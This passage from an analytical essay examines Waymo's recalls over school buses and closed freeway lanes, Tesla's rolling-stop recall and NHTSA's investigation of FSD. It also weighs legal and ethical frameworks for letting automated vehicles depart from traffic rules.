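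This differs from the fault covered by the recall, in which a car moved to clear the way for another vehicle although the bus's signals were still on. Engineers could correct that fault by changing a priority. No ranking of rules would have helped on 12 January, because the software had wrongly classified the signals as off and so did not apply the rule requiring cars to stay stopped for active signals.

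The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An assistant who could not make out the lights might also have answered "No" when "I can't tell" would have been accurate. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered wrongly or what they could see.

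The question also asked only for a fact, whereas under the German arrangement the technical supervisor has to approve a proposed manoeuvre, and only if the data are sufficient to judge it. Someone asked to identify a vehicle may not realise that the car will move as soon as they answer, as they would if asked "May the car drive past this bus?" A month before the incident, NHTSA had sent Waymo an information request asking for the criteria by which the software or remote assistance decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

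### How much a "No" is worth

A car that can't determine whether a bus's signals are active can compare the risk of passing wrongly with the risk of waiting needlessly, as the car behind the stalled van did. If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, passing is better only when the chance that the signals are active is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the car's sensors suggest a 90% chance that the signals are active, and the car asks an assistant who is right 98% of the time. When the signals are active, the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 2% of cases. When they are off, the assistant rightly answers "No" in 98% of cases. (These numbers are illustrative, as neither Waymo's real error rates nor the car's actual belief on 12 January is public.) In 1,000 such encounters, the answers would be:

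| Answer | Signals active | Signals off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| "Yes" | 882 | 2 | 884 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The assistant answers "No" 116 times, and the signals are active in 18 of those cases. A "No" therefore lowers the car's estimate of the chance that the signals are active from 90% to about 16% (18 / 116). That is still more than 150 times the limit for passing, so the car should stay where it is.

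A "No" from an assistant who is right 98% of the time can be wrong 16% of the time, because the signals were usually active when the car asked. The assistant therefore had many more chances to say "No" wrongly than rightly. Software that replaced its own estimate with the assistant's answer would act as if the risk that the signals were active was 2% or even zero.

The result depends little on exactly how many times worse it is to pass the bus wrongly than to wait needlessly. With these beliefs, passing is better only if that ratio is below about 5.4 (98 / 18). Few people would put it that low, given the danger to a child and the short wait. A school bus usually moves on once the children are on board or safely across, whereas a stalled van may block the road for hours.

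A "No" could still be useful when the car's sensors also indicate that the signals are off. This assistant's "No" divides the odds of active signals by 49, so it brings the risk below 1 in 1,001 only if the car's own estimate was already below about 4.7%. If that estimate was below 0.1%, the car did not need the assistant's answer. If it was 90%, a single "No" would be enough only if the assistant missed active signals less than once in about 9,000 cases.

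Asking more assistants helps only if their errors are independent. Two independent assistants who both answer "No" would leave a risk of about 0.4%, which is still too high, and a third "No" would bring it below 0.01%. But three people looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistake. A car would probably learn more by watching the bus for a few more seconds, because flashing lights look dark in some camera frames and lit in others.

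The passing cars raise a similar difficulty. Suppose drivers pass a bus 90% of the time when its signals are off and 10% when they are on. Each passing car then divides the odds that the signals are on by 9. If the software treated the four cars that passed before the assistant's answer as independent evidence, it would lower the chance of active signals from 90% to about 1 in 730. The assistant's "No" would lower it to about 1 in 36,000, far below the limit, and the Waymo car would drive on. But drivers copy one another, and the assistant may also have seen traffic passing the bus and concluded that passing was allowed, so all five pieces of evidence could stem from one driver's mistake.

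An easy safeguard is to have the car wait whenever either the assistant or the car's sensors indicate that the bus's signals are active. If the assistant wrongly says they are active, the wait does little harm. If the assistant says they are off but the sensors suggest otherwise, the car keeps waiting and requests a closer look. This would cause some needless waits, for example behind a bus parked with a faulty stop arm, and those cases would need a slower, more careful procedure.

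Waymo's software may have combined its evidence badly on 12 January, or it may have misperceived the bus. If the estimate from its sensor data was a 3% chance that the signals were active, passing after a "No" was the right choice given the car's information, and the fault was in how it perceived a bus with flashing lights in broad daylight. Either way, the car lacked good enough grounds for passing. The two faults need different repairs, but the published account doesn't include enough information for anyone outside the inquiry to tell which one occurred.

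### Waymo's defence

Waymo points out that none of these incidents led to a collision. It adds in the recall report that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That ability distinguishes the car from a distracted human driver, but a child stepping out from behind a bus may be hidden until the last moment, and one purpose of stopping is to avoid relying on anyone's reactions.

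The absence of collisions is also weak evidence because there were few incidents. Even if one in 100 illegal passes hit a child, there would be about a 74% chance of no collisions in 30 passes.

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had brought its performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Independent analyses support Waymo's claim to be safer overall than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). However, the crash figures cover all journeys, so they do not show how often Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

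Human drivers set a low standard. The Austin district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses, and now records a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations seemed small by comparison. He added that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

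That comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because a fleet of taxis meets far more school buses than one commuter does. But it is fair in that a person usually changes their behaviour after a fine, while Waymo's cars keep driving the same way until engineers find the cause and update the software.

Comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. If the 24 violations and the 7,000 cover the same period, Waymo's cars committed about one in 290 of the illegal passes. They did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped Austin buses. Waymo has said that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the United States, but that figure doesn't show how many occurred in Austin. NHTSA's information request asked how many times each vehicle had encountered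 a stopped school bus.

In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, which is the best evidence that its cars have improved. That period includes about 20 weeks of school. At the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30. Waymo's statement is compatible with NHTSA's finding, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026.

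However, citations miss some violations. In Austin, a car is cited only if a camera records the pass, a reviewer at the camera company selects the video, and the district's police confirm the offence. Where buses have no cameras, a pass can go unrecorded. The first event that Waymo traced to the recalled fault led to no citation. A car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. Waymo's internal records, together with the number of encounters, would show much better than citations whether the cars now stay stopped, but proving that the fault is gone would still take a large number of encounters.

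## Waymo in closed freeway lanes and at dark traffic lights

The school bus incidents involved a wrong priority in Waymo's software and a car that failed to establish that a bus's signals were on. Both kinds of fault recurred in a recall Waymo filed in June 2026, after its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Six months earlier, its cars made the opposite mistake in San Francisco, where they stopped and blocked traffic after a power failure put out the traffic lights.

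### Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into scheduled construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

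On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. His ride may have been one of the seven.

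On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those then able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Five events in one day and seven in another are what one would expect from a fleet running the same software.

### Two causes joined by "and/or"

Waymo attributes the defect to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the first is an error of priority, because a car must recognise a closure before it can weigh it against other hazards.

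| Closure recognised | Closure ranked above lesser hazards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car stays out |
| Yes | No | The car may enter to avoid a lesser hazard |
| No | Yes | The car may enter, because the ranking never applies |
| No | No | The car may enter |

If only one fault were repaired, a car could therefore still enter a closed lane because of the other. The updated software addresses both. According to Waymo, it recognises freeway construction zones better and "more appropriately" prioritises them over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone.

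For the Phoenix events, the report mentions only a failure to recognise the ramp signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes but doesn't specify how many of the seven cars each affected, or what the "other freeway hazards" were. They could have been debris, a braking car or a lorry drifting across its lane. An outsider can't judge how bad the priority was without knowing what the hazards were, since swerving round a plastic bag is a very different decision from swerving round a stationary lorry.

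The priority fault is also easy to miss in the other official documents. The first version of the report, which Waymo filed on 17 June, named both causes but described the planned remedy only as detecting and avoiding construction zones. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, summarises the problem without mentioning priorities. Someone who read only that letter would probably conclude that the cars needed better perception.

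"And/or" may accurately describe even a single car. Perception software usually produces a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that a lane is closed, and the planner multiplies the harm of entering by 10%. The closure then counts for a tenth of what it would if the software were certain, and a modest hazard in the car's own lane can outweigh it. One engineer might call that poor recognition, and another might say the planner should have given more weight to a 10% chance of driving into a work crew.

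### Why a closed lane can look safe

Planners such as the one built by Halder and colleagues rank avoiding a collision above keeping to the lane. This is sensible on an open road. If a ladder falls off a van, the car should cross the lane line to miss it, provided the next lane is free. The main danger in that lane is other vehicles, which the sensors can usually detect.

A boundary marked by cones warns of hazards that the car may be unable to see yet, such as a missing road surface, a worker behind a lorry, or a machine about to reverse. A planner that treats cones only as small objects to avoid hitting can steer between two of them and score the manoeuvre as collision-free.

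A planner that measures safety by the distance to other vehicles may even give the closed lane the best score of any lane, because the cones keep traffic out of it. A short planning period makes this worse. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), a three-second plan covers 75 metres, so if the crew is working 200 metres ahead, nothing within the plan lowers the lane's score.

Once the car is inside, the same priorities can keep it there. To get out, it has to pass between cones again, this time into moving traffic, which the planner treats as a hazard. The lane ahead is clear, so the car seems to have no reason to slow down. This could explain why a car would enter a construction zone and then speed up, as Slade's did, though Waymo has not published how any of the cars made its decisions.

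Ranking closed lanes above every other hazard would also fail, because the right order depends on what the other hazard is and how likely the car is to hit it. Suppose a car that stays in its lane has a 50% chance of hitting the object ahead, and hitting a worker counts as 1,000 units of harm. If the object is a plastic crate, and hitting it counts as 1 unit, entering the closed lane is better only when the chance of hitting a worker there is below 0.05%. If the object is a stationary car, and hitting it counts as 500 units, entering is better whenever that chance is below 25%. The planner therefore has to grade hazards before it can rank them against a closure. Braking in the lane, if there is room, may be better than either option.

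Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall from the same spring. The defect is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. The reason may be another conflict between safety goals, because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous if the vehicles behind cannot stop in time.

### The failures of autumn 2026

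Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

It did not keep them out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the company's next recall filing, that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. In one of the worst, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, dates it to 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

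On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones, bringing the total since 1 October to 11, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

The company can keep its cars away from closures only if it knows where the closures are. A planned ramp closure can go on a list that the cars check before they set off, but a crew may start early, move its cones or close a lane after a crash. Infobae points out that driverless cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and that a sudden change to the road creates a mismatch between the map and what the sensors detect. The car then has to give its sensor data priority over the map, and the sensors have to detect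 the cones correctly.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the agency noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

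Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, and its cars still carried passengers on city streets.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles and including the sixth generation of its driving system as well as the fifth. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

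The new filing may be stronger evidence of a recognition problem than the old one was. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV, but his link leads to Waymo's recall report. The phrase contains nothing about other hazards, so the June update may have corrected the priority without fixing the recognition problem. But "failing to avoid" could also describe a wrong priority.

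These events are rare relative to the size of the service, which makes a repair hard to test. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so 11 entries in 40 days come to about one in every 260,000 trips. But most of those trips may not have gone near a freeway, so the number of closures the cars encountered would be a more useful basis for the rate, as with the school buses.

### Recognising cones and a police traffic break

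Interpreting cones is harder than detecting them. A single cone may have fallen off a lorry, but a row of cones slanting across a lane closes it. The software has to join separate cones into a line, because each gap between them looks like an opening when considered on its own. It also has to work out which side of the line is closed and continue the line across a gap where someone has knocked a cone over. Then it has to follow that line instead of the painted markings and the map for as long as the closure lasts, even where a lorry hides the next cone.

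In a police traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them, without using cones, so that somebody can work on the road ahead. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running one on northbound I-280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past them.

Accounts of what happened differ. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* says officers were holding a stopped line of traffic while debris was cleared. The Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes two police cars weaving to slow traffic that was still moving, with a construction vehicle and workers ahead, and a Waymo car trying to speed past in the left lane. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Police1's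 *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers used their vehicles to block the car and that it then stayed behind them.

Whether the car used the shoulder or an open left lane matters for judging the software. Overtaking on the shoulder would have broken an ordinary traffic rule even without the police. Passing slower cars in an open left lane is normally legal, so in that case the car's only mistake was to miss that the officers had closed every lane, including the ones their cars were not in at that moment. A weaving patrol car leaves a gap first on one side and then on the other, and the road ahead is empty because the police have cleared it. Software that uses only the vehicles' current positions would treat each gap as a chance to overtake.

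The software therefore needs to interpret the movement as an instruction. A weaving patrol car, falling speeds in all lanes and other drivers hanging back suggest a traffic break when they occur together. Flashing lights alone are not enough, since the officer may want other drivers to move aside and let the patrol car through. In Prakken's Dutch example, an official's instruction overrides the ordinary lane rules once the software has that information. In a traffic break, the difficult step is recognising that an officer has given an instruction.

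The June update had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles. But Waymo says this improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it might not apply during a traffic break to clear debris.

An officer's instruction can also remain in force after the officer is out of sight. Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned officers directing traffic by hand at junctions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then temporarily lost sight of them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, gives the fullest description. On 8 May the car stopped when the officer signalled, then crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit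 a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

A car that acts only on what it can see at each moment will disregard an officer's signal to stop as soon as a van blocks its view of the officer. It should instead remember the signal until it sees a new one or a time limit runs out. Engineers have to choose that limit. Without one, the car could wait indefinitely at an empty junction after the officer has left, and a long limit leads to needless waiting. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

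### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo's cars waited needlessly in December 2025, when a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. They stopped at the dead lights and in the middle of intersections, as Police1 mentions in its account of the I-280 incident.

Crossing would not have broken traffic law. In California, a driver who reaches a junction with dead lights must stop and may then proceed with caution when it is safe. A car that stops and stays there follows only the first part of that rule. Stopping in the middle of the junction doesn't satisfy even that part, and it blocks drivers who are following the rule and possibly a fire engine.

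Some hesitation is reasonable at a traffic light that looks dark, because the light may be on but washed out by the sun or hidden by a branch. If the software fails to detect a red light and treats the signal as dead, the car could drive into crossing traffic that has a green light. When dark signals are rare, asking a remote assistant to check is a small burden.

In a power failure, however, requiring cars to ask for confirmation at every dark junction could stop much of a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 cars each take two minutes to drive from one dark junction to the next. If 40 assistants take 20 seconds per answer, they can handle 120 requests a minute, so each car crosses a junction about every 4 minutes 10 seconds and spends more than two of those minutes waiting. With 20 assistants, the wait is over six minutes. Waiting cars also hold up the traffic behind them, including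 other Waymo cars.

Cars would need to ask people for confirmation less often if they shared information. One car that sees no light may have a perception problem, but if 30 cars report the same thing at 30 neighbouring junctions, the cause is almost certainly a power failure. Once a person has confirmed the failure, the other cars could treat dark signals in that area as out of service without asking again. They would still have to judge when it was safe to cross, among human drivers who may not agree on whose turn it is.

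### Whether one setting could have prevented both failures

The simplest setting to change would be how sure a car must be before it goes ahead. Suppose the threshold is 99% for every manoeuvre. A car at a junction where the traffic lights are out is 97% sure that it can cross safely, so it waits. A car beside a row of cones is 99.5% sure that the next lane is open, so it enters. No single threshold would let the first car cross and keep the second out, because the first requires a threshold of 97% or lower and the second requires one above 99.5%.

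The two situations need different thresholds because the harms differ. At a junction where everyone has stopped, cars cross slowly and a collision is likely to be less severe, while waiting does more harm as traffic backs up. If crossing wrongly is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the formula used for the stalled van gives a threshold of about 95%, and the car goes. On the freeway, wrongly entering a closed lane can kill a worker, and staying in an open lane usually does little harm. If entering wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as staying out needlessly, the threshold is about 99.9%, and the car stays out.

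Separate thresholds would still depend on accurate estimates. A car that has not recognised the cones may estimate a 99.99% probability that the lane is open, which would exceed any threshold an engineer was likely to choose.

It is also unclear what a more cautious setting would do on a freeway. Any Bay Area car that entered a closure because of a wrong priority was already trying to avoid a hazard. If engineers had made it more cautious about objects in its own lane but no more cautious about cones, it might have swerved into the construction zone sooner.

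## Tesla's rolling stops and who may permit a departure

Tesla deliberately programmed some of its cars to break a traffic rule, whereas Waymo never intended its cars to pass stopped school buses or drive among construction cones. For about 15 months, the Teslas could roll slowly through stop signs when the software judged the junction to be clear. Tesla had written down exactly when they could do this, but it is far from obvious that a company is entitled to decide that.

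The function was part of a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, not an ADS. A driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

### Seven conditions

At an all-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists what had to be true before a car could enter one without stopping:

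1. The function was switched on in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. These conditions are much stricter than Sartor and Wyner's runtime clause, and probably stricter than the habits of many human drivers.

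Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. It met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss how the function worked, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars. The recall report describes the decision as voluntary and estimates that 100% of the cars had the defect. The function was working as designed, so every car with it had the defect. An over-the-air update then disabled the function.

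### Why Tesla had to remove it

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. The recall report lists speeds of up to 5.6 mph. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

A safety defect does not require a crash, however. Insurance Journal reports that NHTSA pointed to the federal law against selling defective vehicles. The recall report explains the danger in only one sentence, saying that entering the junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of collision. The seven conditions suggest a fuller explanation.

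Three of the conditions depend on the car's perception, which can miss a cyclist. A complete stop gives the car more time to notice one, and the function removed that time whenever the software detected nobody. Tesla also had to decide which pedestrians were "relevant" and how much visibility was "sufficient". Both terms are open to interpretation, and the recall report defines neither.

More importantly, all seven conditions concern when rolling through seems safe, and none gives a reason to do it. Nobody is in danger behind the stop line, and nothing blocks the road. Rolling through also saves little more than a second, plus however long the car would have stood still. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph at 2 metres per second squared and then accelerates at the same rate takes 2.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres, compared with 1.25 seconds at a steady 5.6 mph. If hitting a cyclist is a million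 times as bad as losing two seconds, rolling through is the better choice only when it adds less than about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one.

In Tesla's defence, a car at that speed can stop within about 2 metres if it reacts in half a second, so it could avoid many pedestrians it detected late. But it would be less able to avoid a driver on the crossing road who ignored their own stop sign.

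The conditions also had no legal force, because they existed only in Tesla's software. Switching the function on didn't make the rolling stops legal either, since drivers cannot exempt themselves from a stop sign.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into other traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most reports concern cars that ran a red light or moved into an opposing lane.

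No announced Tesla feature permits either manoeuvre, so there is no list of conditions to assess. The cause could be a misread signal, a wrong map or a bad choice by the planner. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving on. This suggests that the software had some basis for stopping and then cleared the car to go, whether or not its own rules allowed that. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which points to a repeatable fault rather than chance. Tesla has since taken action there.

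NHTSA is particularly interested in whether FSD's unexpected actions leave the driver unable to supervise it. Drivers who had switched on rolling stops could expect them, but if a car moves off from a red light without warning, its driver may have only a second or two to work out what is happening and brake.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that December, raised the number of complaints to 62 and added violations at railway crossings. For each crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether it classified them correctly, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. With those answers, NHTSA could tell whether a car mistook a red light for green or recognised the red light and went anyway.

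The answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. Jain (2026), in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, reported in March that NHTSA had granted five more weeks, with over 8,000 records of potential, unconfirmed violations to review. Electrek described the investigation as still running that month. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*, from October 2026, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

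Removing the rolling-stop function did not guarantee that Teslas would stop at stop signs. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, has not been established.

Tesla's robotaxis, which use an ADS, raise the question of responsibility more sharply. According to UA.News, NHTSA is considering whether to investigate a petition's allegation that the robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition cites three videos and lists four incidents, and no crashes have been reported.

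### Letting existing law decide

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the legal system already provides grounds for breaking rules, above all the necessity defence, so developers don't need to invent their own. In Florida, for example, the defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm that they did not intentionally cause, and had no reasonable lawful way to avoid it. The harm they avoided must also outweigh the harm they caused. The defendant admits breaking the law, and a judge or jury decides whether it was necessary.

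D'Amato and colleagues turn this into a test that a planner can apply before it acts. The vehicle may set aside a traffic rule only if:

- this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe,
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision,
- the vehicle predicts that obeying the rule would cause greater harm, and
- breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care owed to another road user.

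Otherwise, it must follow explicit rules. Where a rule uses words that call for judgement, such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the software may choose an interpretation that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. For instance, if the law allows crossing the centre line to pass an "obstruction", the software may count a double-parked car as one. Developers who think an explicit rule does more harm than good should raise it with regulators.

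At an empty all-way stop, no collision is imminent and the rule is explicit, so the car stops. It could roll through only in an unusual case, such as when a lorry is about to hit it from behind and the crossing road is clear.

Mounting the pavement is a harder case. If a child runs into the road and the only escape is an empty pavement, the car may mount it. If an ambulance needs to get past, no collision is imminent, so the first condition fails even though a patient may be dying. Whether the car may move onto the pavement for the ambulance depends on how the law is worded. Section 34 of Britain's Road Traffic Act, quoted in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), excuses driving off the road to save life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". That phrase needs interpretation, so the software may be allowed to move aside, which a plain ban would not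 permit. Under these principles, vague wording gives a vehicle more freedom than precise wording does, though it also makes the law difficult to encode.

A more troubling result comes from the minimum "duty of care" distance that D'Amato and colleagues have the planner keep from other road users. In one example, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes, although it will hit the pedestrian. It may not swerve even if it would miss both the pedestrian and the oncoming car, when doing so would bring it within the minimum distance of that car. D'Amato and colleagues accept that too large a distance rules out some of the car's options. The engineers who set the distance can therefore determine whether the car hits the pedestrian.

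They do this to stop software from trading one person's safety against another's. In their view, someone driving lawfully in the opposite lane has a right not to become part of the accident. This position is defensible, and it means the planner doesn't have to compare injuries. But a human driver who squeezed past the oncoming car and saved the pedestrian would probably get thanks rather than blame.

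### Letting the public set the weights

Reed and colleagues doubt that written rules, old or new, can cover enough situations. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of how much society values different outcomes, which the vehicle would use to compare its options. Governments would define the function after public consultation, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. Different countries could choose different values. Manufacturers could give their cars a sporty or comfortable driving style within the function's limits, but owners could not alter the function.

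They support this with responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, a body that reviews the law. The consultation drew 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. Most thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the kerb as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people with impaired sight or hearing might be unable to get out of the way.

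Reed and colleagues do not supply a function, so this proposal gives no fixed answer for either the stop sign or the pavement. Suppose legislators counted a serious injury as 10 million times as bad as one second of delay. Skipping a two-second stop would be worthwhile if it added less than a one-in-5-million chance of such an injury. If they counted the injury as 100 million times as bad, the limit would be one in 50 million, and a car that could roll through a junction under the first function might have to stop there.

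Reed and colleagues want safety to come before travel time, but both stopping and rolling through carry risks. They cite a study by Goodall which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind and suggested that their behaviour at junctions was a likely cause. A function that counted only safety could therefore favour rolling through if a car was close behind and the junction was clear.

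In the pavement case, the function would weigh the risk to people walking there against the risk of staying on the road, or against the patient's need for the ambulance. A public body would decide how much each of these counts, but the company's own perception and prediction software would estimate how likely each harm is in a given scene. If that software wrongly puts the chance of a hidden pedestrian at one in a billion, the car can apply the public body's weights correctly and still run someone over.

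The proposal still has an advantage over Tesla's list. The public would know what trade-off the car was making and could change it through elected representatives. After a crash, the manufacturer would have to show that the car had followed the agreed function, instead of defending a function of its own.

### What 18 experts thought

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) study ordinary driving rather than emergencies. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort and trip efficiency.

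The experts then watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at half the vehicle's speed. Crossing the solid double yellow lines was illegal, the opposite lane was empty for the moment, and a passenger was in a hurry to reach a meeting. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why.

Some experts expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Others expected the person inside to lose patience, take control and overtake. Several said that the vehicle should overtake, for reasons such as traffic flow, the cyclist's discomfort at being followed and the risk of frustrating drivers behind. The only expert who said that it should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles.

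Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. The first is that safety always takes priority. The second is that when strict compliance gets in the way of legitimate aims such as comfort, efficiency or air quality, the vehicle should do the practical thing, provided that safety is "fully maintained". The third is that obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited departures may be justified when the law conflicts with more important values.

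Tesla's function comes closest to passing this test. A rolling stop is slightly quicker and more comfortable, and the seven conditions were meant to keep it safe. Whether it passes depends on how strictly "fully" is interpreted. If no added risk is acceptable, the car has to stop, because rolling through gives it less time to look. If a small added risk is acceptable, Tesla could have argued that its conditions were enough. Mounting an empty pavement for an ambulance raises the same issue, although the reason for doing it is much stronger. The guidelines don't specify how much risk is compatible with maintaining safety or who measures it, but Suryana and colleagues suggest that policymakers set bounds within which vehicles may be flexible.

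The interviews are good evidence of which reasons experts consider relevant, but weak evidence that overtaking was right. The interviewers asked for predictions about the video, so only experts who volunteered an opinion said what the vehicle should do. The lane in the video was empty, but a car could still have been out of sight, and the scenario stated that no safe passing zone was visible. Most of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the sample included almost no lawyers, who might well have split differently.

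### What the law permits

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard tolerates an occasional breach, but the Act doesn't list any departures as permitted or justified. Ministers assess the vehicle before authorising it, and they can later penalise the company or withdraw the authorisation.

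In making that judgement, they must consider a statement of safety principles, which the Act says must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government asked for evidence on the statement in 2025 and planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. The wording matters because a careful and competent driver sometimes mounts a kerb but should not roll through a stop sign.

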